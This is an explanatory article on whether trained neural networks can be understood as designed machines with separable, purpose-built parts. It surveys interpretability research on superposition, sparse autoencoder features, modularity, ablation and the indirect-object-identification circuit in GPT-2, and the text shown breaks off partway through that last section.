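# Reasoning about trained neural networks as if they had been designed

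## What does it mean to treat a trained network as a designed machine?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic process adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody writes down the steps the finished program uses to turn a question into an answer, but people who study these programs often describe them as they would an engine or a radio. They say that one part detects faces, that another holds the goal, or that removing a third would remove a dangerous skill. The *designed-artifact assumption* is the habit of treating a trained network this way, as if it had separable, purpose-built parts. The term covers several related habits, which nobody defends as a doctrine. The assumption matters for AI safety because predictions of how an AI system might fail and arguments that a system is safe both depend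 on some idea of what is inside it.

### Networks and training

A neuron is the smallest working unit of a network. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons side by side, and a deep network stacks many layers, so that the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next.

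The language models behind chatbots mostly use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer first turns each word or word fragment of its input into a long list of numbers, a vector, and carries one such vector per fragment through all its layers as a running state. Researchers call this running state the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternate along it. An attention layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes which earlier words bear on the current one and copies information from their vectors into the current word's vector. A layer of ordinary neurons then processes each word's vector on its own. Every layer adds its result to the running state and leaves the rest in place:

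new state = old state + output of the layer

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) describes a transformer's heads and neurons as all reading from and adding to the same shared vector. In principle, each of them can therefore affect everything that comes after it, unlike a fuel pump, which connects to particular pipes.

Training starts from random weights. The developers choose a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that really came next in the training text. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

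w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is the list of all the weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes (one per weight), and η is a small number that sets the step size. The course notes *Neural Networks I*, from Boston University, compare this to getting down a mountain in fog by finding the steepest way down, taking a few steps, and looking again.

The loss depends only on the network's outputs, not its internal steps, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs get the same loss, even if a person could follow only one of them. Developers choose the number of layers and heads, the training data and the loss. But as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting *mechanisms*, the internal steps by which the network produces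 a given behaviour.

### How researchers look inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these mechanisms. Its practitioners want to predict what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried, and to change what it does. Sharkey and colleagues describe the main approach as reverse engineering. The researcher breaks the network into simpler pieces, guesses what each piece does, and tests the guess, as an engineer could with an unfamiliar engine.

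The pieces can be *components*, such as a single neuron, an attention head or a layer, or they can be *features*. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and north-east is a direction that involves both. Similarly, a vector of several thousand activations fixes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a property such as "this text is in French" may correspond to a direction that involves many neurons. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

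A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. The idea became prominent with work on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that they could trace how a network builds a circle detector from curve detectors, and a car detector from wheel and window detectors. They also made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

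To test a guess about a component, researchers often use *ablation*, in which they remove or overwrite the component's output and see what changes. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes an example. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked up which activations were strongest while the model produced this answer. Some of the strongest were associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates, or with Bible verses, and among dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

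The demonstration shows the appeal of treating networks as machines. Somebody found a part that was causing a fault and switched it off, and the fault went away. How much more we can conclude from this depends on what "part" and "causing" mean.

### Four claims inside one assumption

To treat a network as a designed machine is to believe some or all of the following.

- *Separability*: the network divides into parts that interact much more within themselves than with one another. Such a part is a *module*.
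- *Purpose*: each part is for something, so that a description of its job explains why it is there and what it does.
- *Single mechanism*: each behaviour comes from one set of internal steps, which a researcher could find and, if need be, disable.
- *Repeatability*: another training run, with other random starting weights or the data in another order, would produce the same mechanism.

All of these hold, more or less, in a pocket calculator's adder. The simplest kind of adder is a row of identical units, one for each binary column. Each unit takes one digit from each of the two numbers and a carry from the column to its right, and outputs a digit of the sum and a carry for the column to its left. The units are connected only by the carry wires, and the engineer's drawing names each unit's job. There is only one route to the answer. Every calculator of the same model contains the same circuit.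 Anyone who understands the drawing can predict the effects of damage. If the carry wire between the fourth and fifth columns is cut, every sum that needs that carry comes out 16 too small, while all the others stay correct.

A network trained on millions of sums might add as reliably as the calculator and look the same from outside. Inside, the neurons that handle carrying might also take part in something unrelated. Some neurons might respond clearly to certain digits but contribute nothing to the answer. The network might use one procedure for small sums that were common in training and another for the rest, or it might run two procedures every time. A second network, trained from a different random start, might work differently. Correct answers can't rule out any of these possibilities. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned addition on a clock face, where the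 total wraps around, using a method based on waves, whereas a person would carry digits.

Each claim can be true to a degree. Two modules may exchange a little information or a lot, and a circuit may account for 95 per cent of a behaviour or half of it. One claim can also be true while another is false. A clearly separate part may have no job if it arose as a side effect of something else; biologists have argued for decades over how common such by-products are in organisms. Parts with clear jobs may not be separable when many features share the same neurons. Ten training runs might produce ten clean but different mechanisms, or the same tangled mechanism each time.

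Even designed things satisfy the claims imperfectly. An aircraft has backup systems, so some of its functions have several mechanisms, though its engineers know about them and have documented them. A different engineer might have chosen a faster kind of adder, so repeatability is a property of one blueprint more than of addition. The online essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* points out that a codebase can seem to run smoothly until someone reads it and finds decades of hacks and coincidences. The designed machine in the assumption is therefore an ideal, closer to a textbook diagram than to most working software.

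Few people hold all four claims about neural networks. People typically hold one or two, sometimes without noticing, and assume another in the course of an argument.

### The design stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of this way of thinking in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguishes three strategies for predicting a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one works from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational player and works out its best move. From the *design stance*, which lies between them, one divides the system into functional parts and predicts its behaviour by assuming that each part does its job. A radio engineer does this when working from a wiring diagram, without examining what the resistors and transistors are made of.

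In Dennett's account, one adopts the design stance because it predicts well, and gives it up where it fails. Dennett also applied it to things that nobody built, such as a shrub that grows denser after heavy pruning. So a researcher can describe an attention head's job without believing that anybody assigned it.

Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, noticed that Dennett wavered on this point and proposed splitting the stance in two. The *teleological design stance* assumes only that a thing has parts with functions. The *intentional designer stance* also assumes that a rational agent gave it those parts for a reason. Almost nobody takes the second stance toward the inside of a trained network. The designed-artifact assumption is a case of the teleological stance, so the fact that no one designed the network does not refute it.

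The missing designer matters, however, when something goes wrong. Design-stance predictions hold only as long as no part malfunctions. According to Vermaas and colleagues, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker objected to Dennett that what counts as a malfunction in an artefact depends on the intentions of its designers or users. Suppose a researcher labels a neuron a dog detector, but it also responds to the fronts of cars. With a radio part, the researcher could check the wiring diagram to find out whether the part is faulty or the label is wrong. A trained network comes with no such diagram, so the researcher has to decide from the behaviour alone, and can easily keep an appealing label by dismissing the exceptions as noise.

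### Search, design and growth

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) tries to identify what is missing from things that nobody designed. On Flint's account, a designer alternates between construction, which is putting materials together until something works, and factorization, which is rearranging the result into pieces that each come with a "helpful story", meaning an account that is both simple and accurate. For example, a programmer who stores data in a database needs to know only that one command adds a row and another retrieves it. The programmer can rely on that story because the people who built the database designed it to make the story true. Flint defines a *comprehensible artifact* as one that has a helpful story and is made of comprehensible parts, with only a limited amount of glue between them. By this definition a car is comprehensible, but a tree still isn't, even after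 centuries of botany.

Flint sees machine learning as search, and search as construction without factorization. The process tries changes and keeps what scores well. Flint argues that the results will be hard to understand because only a tiny share of possible networks have a tidy internal structure, much as the vast majority of Python programs that run are spaghetti code. Even a search that started from a tidy network would probably drift further from it with each step, unless something prevented this.

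The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that only a wish for comprehensibility could keep the search among comprehensible designs. Flint's own examples give reason to doubt this. Trees and human bodies contain subsystems, presumably because, as Flint suggests, a genome can store only a limited amount of information. If a storage limit can push evolution towards separate parts, some pressure in training might do the same to networks without anyone intending it. Experiments would have to settle whether it does. Either way, an engineer's account of a car is reliable because people built the car to fit it, whereas an account of a trained network comes after training, and each part of it needs evidence.

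Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in "Grown, Not Crafted", the second chapter of their book. According to the chapter's online resources, AI systems break many of the assumptions that people bring to human inventions. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares training to supplying a plant with water, soil and sunlight, which a gardener can do without knowing anything about photosynthesis. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They write that its engineers could have explained exactly what every number inside it meant. They admire the Transluce demonstration, but note that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. They guess that interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had, though they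 say they did not calculate this figure.

"Grown, not crafted" is hard to dispute as a statement about human knowledge, but it implies almost nothing about a network's structure. Plants grow, and they have roots and leaves, which are fairly separable, have functions, and are much the same in every seedling. Someone can therefore fully accept the slogan and still believe any of the four claims.

Dean Ball goes further in the essay *On AI "Black Boxes"*. Ball regards networks as emergent orders, like markets, which are products of human action that no human designed. Ball argues that such orders tend to resist rational explanation, and that some of what is inside a network will have no explanation that satisfies a human reader. Ball cites the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who thinks that requiring networks to be understandable would cut machine learning off from the processes that make it work.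 Ball supports these claims mostly with analogy and Wolfram's general theory of computation, and concedes that the tools for picking features out of language models have worked better than expected.

### A conjecture that networks are understandable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that networks are grown and not built. They worry that interpretability cannot succeed if there are many *alien concepts*, which matter to a network's computation but which no amount of effort or translation could make intelligible to humans. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that there are few or none. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, within some class of explanatory complexity; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde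 and Jaburi argue that the field needs at least the weak form, but they offer no arguments that the principle is true. Nobody can test it strictly yet, because they leave the definition of the complexity class to later work.

This principle is separate from the four claims, though easily confused with them. A network could divide perfectly into modules that each compute something people can't understand, or it could be a tangle that people eventually understand, given enough time and good notation. Elsewhere, Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to the single-mechanism claim. They hold that a network contains an idealised true explanation of its own behaviour, and they argue in the longer version of their article that this explanation is unique. But a unique true explanation might still describe two procedures running side by side.

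Some people want to make the assumption true. In its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company Goodfire proposes using interpretability to steer training, rather than writing networks by hand. It plans to split a model into distinct parts, attach meanings to them, see which parts a given training example would change, and allow only the wanted changes. For example, training on text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate improves the arithmetic but also teaches the pirate talk. Goodfire can break a single update into labelled pieces, some for mathematics and some for pirates, but simply deleting the pirate pieces from each update fails because the model learns another way to produce the same speech. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem. The plan depends on separability and purpose, at least roughly, but the pirate example is evidence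 against the idea that a behaviour has only one mechanism to remove.

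## Does a trained network divide into parts with one job each?

Some neurons in trained networks have one job, such as the curve detectors in image-recognition networks. An engineer who built a network by hand would probably give every neuron a single job like this. But many trained neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, like a dog detector that also responds to the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons in large language models seem to rarely match one clean feature.

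This doesn't settle the question, because features can be directions that involve many neurons, and each direction might have one job even if the individual neurons have several.

### Three features in two neurons

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, but three features would help the network with its task. Two numbers can't hold three independent quantities. They can come close, however, if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart:

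A = (1, 0)   B = (−0.5, 0.87)   C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, for B and C. Elhage and colleagues call such false readings interference. Many neurons already set negative values to zero, which removes these false readings.

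| Features present | Activations | Readings of A, B, C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both read at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the layer looks the same as it does when none are present.

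The amount of interference therefore depends on how often features occur together. If three features are each present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently, then only about 1 per cent of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57 per cent. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, they stored all five, in a pentagon.

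In the three-feature example, neither neuron has one job. The first has an activation of 1 for A and −0.5 for B and for C. The second does not respond to A and responds to B and C with opposite signs. Switching off the first neuron removes A, but it also lowers the readings of B and C from 1 to 0.75. Reading off A first, and subtracting its direction only when the reading is above zero, would leave B and C intact whenever they occur alone. So the features are roughly separable, but only for someone who knows their directions.

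Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, so interference between any two features can be small. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If they are right, treating a network as if it had been designed might work better for the larger network than for the actual one, and a good enough tool could recover the larger network.

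It is still unclear how far this applies to large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, classifies superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, since they can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

Not every feature is a direction, either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit sums as points on a spiral. It also describes a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. When researchers looked for directions that distinguished black pieces from white, they got at most 75 per cent of the squares right. When they looked for "my pieces" and "your pieces" instead, they got 99 per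 cent. The model represented the board cleanly, but not in the format an engineer would have guessed first.

### Dictionaries of features

If the useful parts are directions that nobody knows in advance, researchers need a way to find them. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

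z = σ(W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂z + b₂
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty for a z that is not sparse)

Here h is the original vector, z is the long list, ĥ is the reconstruction, and σ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights that the autoencoder learns, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions have no penalty and simply keep the largest entries. Each entry of z has its own direction, which is a column of W₂. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one feature, because rebuilding a vector from only a few entries requires informative ones.

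The entries often look like features. Lee and colleagues mention the best-known example, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its activation, the model wrote more about the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction is related to the bridge and affects what the model writes. It is much weaker evidence that the direction is one of the model's own parts, because a different dictionary might have divided the same activations differently.

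One reason to doubt that a network divides this way is that the features found in it depend on the size of the dictionary used to find them. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for the word "bank" that a larger dictionary could split into investment banks and river banks. A larger dictionary can also create exceptions to a general feature. For instance, a feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would then miss "short".

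*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests whether these changes lead towards a final set of units as dictionaries grow. It finds that larger dictionaries contain some features that smaller ones lack, along with variants of features that the smaller ones already had. It also uses a second autoencoder to split many of the directions that the first one found. A feature for Einstein, for example, splits into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. The paper concludes that larger dictionaries are unlikely to yield one correct set of units for every purpose, and that the choice of size is subjective.

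The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, and changed only those weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, both for reading the feature and for writing it back. The two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 per cent for the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Bigger dictionaries agreed less, longer training increased agreement, and an older type of autoencoder was more stable than the newer type in most of the tests. Features without a match were often understandable. One,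 for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The language model stayed the same, so the disagreement came from the autoencoders, and the experiment did not test whether two training runs of the language model itself would agree.

More recent work makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in other runs. On average a feature reappeared in about three quarters of them, but most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. Deleting the reliable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unreliable ones. The unreliable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.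 Together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise, but each run divided that region into different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment used an old, small model and a dictionary one eighth the size of the one for Llama 3, so the figure of three quarters probably overstates how well the method works. Still, the two studies are fairly consistent. Some directions are robust enough to treat as parts, but for others the evidence supports only a region, and the analyst's tool determines the boundaries within it. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the model's true features.

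Dictionaries also leave out some of what a network computes. A cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary related to the sparse autoencoder, imitates what the layers of neurons compute. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers replaced all those layers in an 18-layer model with one, the model's most likely next word stayed the same for only about half of the prompts.

### Looking for modules in the weights

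Even a perfect list of a network's features wouldn't show that it has modules. Showing that requires studying the network's connections or the effects of changing them. Three influential attempts to do this date from 2021 to 2023.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph of connected neurons, with the size of each weight as the strength of the connection. An algorithm divided the neurons into groups so that as little connection strength as possible crossed between them. Their score adds up, over all groups, the share of each group's total connection strength that leads outside it, so a score of zero would mean completely separate modules. Uneven weights can produce clusters by chance, so they also shuffled each trained network's weights and scored the result. The trained networks were often more clustered than their shuffled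 versions. This is evidence of structure, but a network can be more clustered than its shuffled versions while most of its connections still cross between groups. The score also doesn't measure whether a group has a job.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) trained a network on several tasks, froze its weights, and then searched for the smallest set of weights that could still do one of the tasks. Different operations, such as addition and multiplication, relied on partly different weights, as one would expect of modules. But the networks seldom reused a module. When a network had to add either of two pairs of numbers, it tended to use separate weights for each pair, whereas a programmer would have written one addition routine and used it for both.

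The third study tested whether finding a part tells people where to intervene. Earlier work had looked for the place where a language model stores a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Researchers added noise to the model's vectors for "Eiffel Tower" until it lost the answer, then restored the original values in one layer at a time. They took the fact to be stored in the layers where this brought the answer back, and they built editing methods that rewrote weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked individual facts and found that knowing where a fact seemed to be stored was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where the test had found little, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer. One likely reason these edits work is that every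 layer adds to the same running state, so a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes.

These are early results, from small networks or from language models that are now old, and later work has qualified them. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that edits held up better under rephrased questions and attempts to retrain the old fact when they restricted the edits to components that look the fact up than when they chose components by their effect on the output. So locating a mechanism can help if the researcher has identified a step in the computation and not merely a place where interference changes the output. Tests that delete components can also mislead, because other components may compensate for the loss.

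Other findings suggest that some components once thought to do a job alone share it with others. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If the text contains A B C and later A B again, the head attends to the C that followed the first B and makes C more likely to come next. It was among the best examples of a component with one job. Barez and colleagues report that later analyses attribute the same behaviour to many interacting features across several layers. The head still does what the original description said, but it produces only part of the behaviour.

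### One picture, two networks

All of these studies measured how tidy a trained network is, but none could show how tidy a network with the same behaviour could have been. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a rare case in which two networks with the same behaviour can be compared, and one is much tidier than the other.

Each network is tiny and draws a single picture. It takes the position of a pixel and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting a neuron's activation at every position likewise gives an image of everything that neuron ever does, and no such complete image can be made for a neuron in a language model.

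The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and recombined the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. Networks began small and occasionally gained a neuron or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. They had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

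To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered one that performed the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random numbers and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two skulls look the same, but the networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the left and right halves match only in the final output.

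Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side and did nothing else.

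They call the untidy pattern a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected places, and entangled because things that ought to be independent affect one another. The ideal is a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity appears once and independent things stay separate. Csordás and colleagues' networks were fractured in this sense because they had two sets of weights for addition.

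Kumar and colleagues checked whether the gradient-trained network might be tidy in directions that don't line up with single neurons, as superposition would suggest. They looked for such directions with a standard statistical method, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The disorder remained in both tests, and also when they used a more conventional type of neuron.

They attribute the difference mainly to history. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps of the lineage, long before anything looked like a skull, and everything later built on that symmetry. Gradient descent fitted the finished picture from the start, and nothing in that process favored finding symmetry first. They also cite a 2011 experiment that ran an evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals,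 which suggests that having a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

The study has serious limits, some of which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. It is a position paper meant to start a discussion, and it relies on three pictures and on judgements by eye. The comparison was also uneven. Each target picture came from an evolved network, so a tidy solution was sure to exist, which is not true of most tasks. Visitors to Picbreeder kept the networks whose offspring varied in appealing ways, so they were selecting for something close to what the weight test measures. The gradient-trained network saw only one picture. Training on millions of skulls might push a network to represent symmetry once, a possibility Kumar and colleagues leave open.

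The evidence about large models is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but went wrong with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it didn't have one procedure for adding. GPT-4 got both right, but correct answers can't show whether it had a single procedure or just more special-case procedures. The experiment shows that a network can perform well without dividing into parts with one job each, but it doesn't show how far this is true of today's language models.

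There is some evidence that the difference matters in practice. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied the tendency of networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. In one experiment, they built some networks by hand to compute the V-shaped function y = |x| with its symmetry explicit, and trained others on it from scratch. They then repeatedly retrained both kinds on the right half alone, first towards a V with a different slope and then back. The hand-built networks preserved the left half much better, because changing the slope on one side changed it on the other. The skull networks behaved similarly. The advantage disappeared when the new task didn't fit the symmetry or differed too much from the old one, so a tidy structure helps only with changes that follow its own divisions.

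### What makes the parts come out clean

If training can produce either kind of network, something must determine which kind it produces. Biologists had asked the same question about organisms. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews two of their answers, both from computer simulations.

Modules may form because goals change. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small logic circuits whose task switched back and forth every 20 generations. Both versions depended on whether the first two inputs differed and whether the last two differed. In one version the circuit had to report whether both pairs differed, and in the other whether at least one did. The circuits evolved a separate module for each comparison and a third that combined the results, so a few changes to the third module were enough when the task switched. When the task stayed constant,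 the circuits that evolved worked but had no such divisions. According to Salatiello, simulations suggest that changing environments generally favour modules, especially when the goals change but their sub-tasks stay the same.

The other answer is that a penalty on connections favours modules. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks to recognise patterns on the two halves of an artificial retina, keeping the task constant. The networks did not divide into modules when selected for performance alone. When the researchers also penalised connections, the networks split into a left and a right module and performed at least as well.

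Ordinary training only partly meets these conditions. A language model is trained on a huge variety of tasks that share sub-tasks, and Salatiello points to studies in which training on several tasks at once made networks more modular. But the tasks are all mixed together, without the alternation that favored easily rewired circuits in Kashtan and Alon's work. Standard training also doesn't penalize a connection between two particular neurons. A long connection in a brain takes up space and uses energy, but in a typical network layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and the computer does the same multiplications whether or not the weights are useful.

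The wiring does seem to matter for the picture-drawing networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with the sparse wiring of an evolved network, reset most of its weights to random values, and trained it by gradient descent. The trained network had partly symmetric features. They also took fully connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons became visibly tidier. Three standard pruning methods that left equally few weights didn't achieve this. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and networks with fewer or more layers were worse. To score tidiness, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and used an image-reading AI model to check whether the picture still showed the same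 object. This measure is rough because a weight that has hardly any effect passes as easily as one that neatly opens a mouth.

Developers can also reward tidiness directly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and trained the first both to do its task and to be easy to compress. Regular patterns compress better than irregular ones, and their butterfly networks became much more symmetric inside. They also tried the method on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock face with 97 hours. Such models often memorise the training examples quickly but start to solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. The transformer needed about 79,000 steps to reach that point with standard settings, and about a twelfth as many with the extra training signal,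 not counting the work of training the second network. In this case tidiness came with better learning, but the problem had a neat solution to find.

In language models, this kind of separation has had greater drawbacks. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which almost all the weights were exactly zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. This favoured networks with few connections, much as Clune, Mouret and Lipson's method did. According to Barez and colleagues, with fewer than 1 per cent of the weights left, the circuits for particular behaviours became far smaller. A behaviour failed when the researchers removed its circuit and survived when they kept only that circuit. But sparser models performed worse. Larger sparse models eased this trade-off, but they were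 hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest language models have many thousands of times more weights than that. Training also took much more computing power than usual.

A constraint on one part of a network can also shift the mixing of features to another part. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Anthropic that used a type of neuron that suppresses its neighbours when it responds strongly. More neurons then had a single clear meaning, but the suppressed neurons still carried weak mixtures of features, which a later step that rescales activations amplified again.

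With *gradient routing*, developers choose where a module will form before training, so they don't have to find it afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method, which lets chosen training examples update only chosen parts of a network. In one test, they trained a small language model on children's stories and sent what it learned from stories about forests into a set of extra neurons. When they deleted those neurons, the model became much worse at forest stories, and retraining didn't easily bring the ability back. Related material tended to collect in the same place even when nobody had labelled it. However, results depend heavily on which examples and neurons the developer chooses, and removing the unwanted ability without harming the rest of the model is hard. Apart from this related material, the method separates only what the developer labelled and leaves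 everything else as ordinary training would.

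## If removing a part changes little, was it unimportant?

Researchers often conclude that a component was unimportant if ablating it hardly changes the output, just as a mechanic can reasonably conclude that a part did nothing if the engine runs exactly as before without it. The researchers' conclusion relies on the single-mechanism claim, because a second mechanism might be doing the same job. It also relies on separability, because the remaining components have to carry on as they did before.

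*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability, gives a small example where this inference fails. The input X is either 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. An OR gate then outputs 1 if at least one node is 1. If a researcher removes A by fixing it at 0, the output still equals X because B still copies the input. Removing only B changes nothing either. Someone who tested the nodes one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both leaves the output stuck at 0.

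This situation is called overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the effect. To reveal it, the researcher can force A to 1 when X is 0. The output becomes 1, which couldn't happen if only B were connected to it. The same test works for B. So inserting a wrong value can expose a connection that deletion hides. The right values to insert are obvious here because the wiring is known. The paper acknowledges that finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where redundant routes may work only in some contexts.

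### Completing a sentence with a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 small, a real language model that has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They studied a task called *indirect object identification*, or IOI, in which the model has to supply the next word of an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary".

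A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured how much higher the right name's logit was than the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do something close to this:

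- Some heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. They include induction heads, which here help to mark the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next word.
- Four heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Three *name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

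Two more heads, the *negative name movers*, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss.

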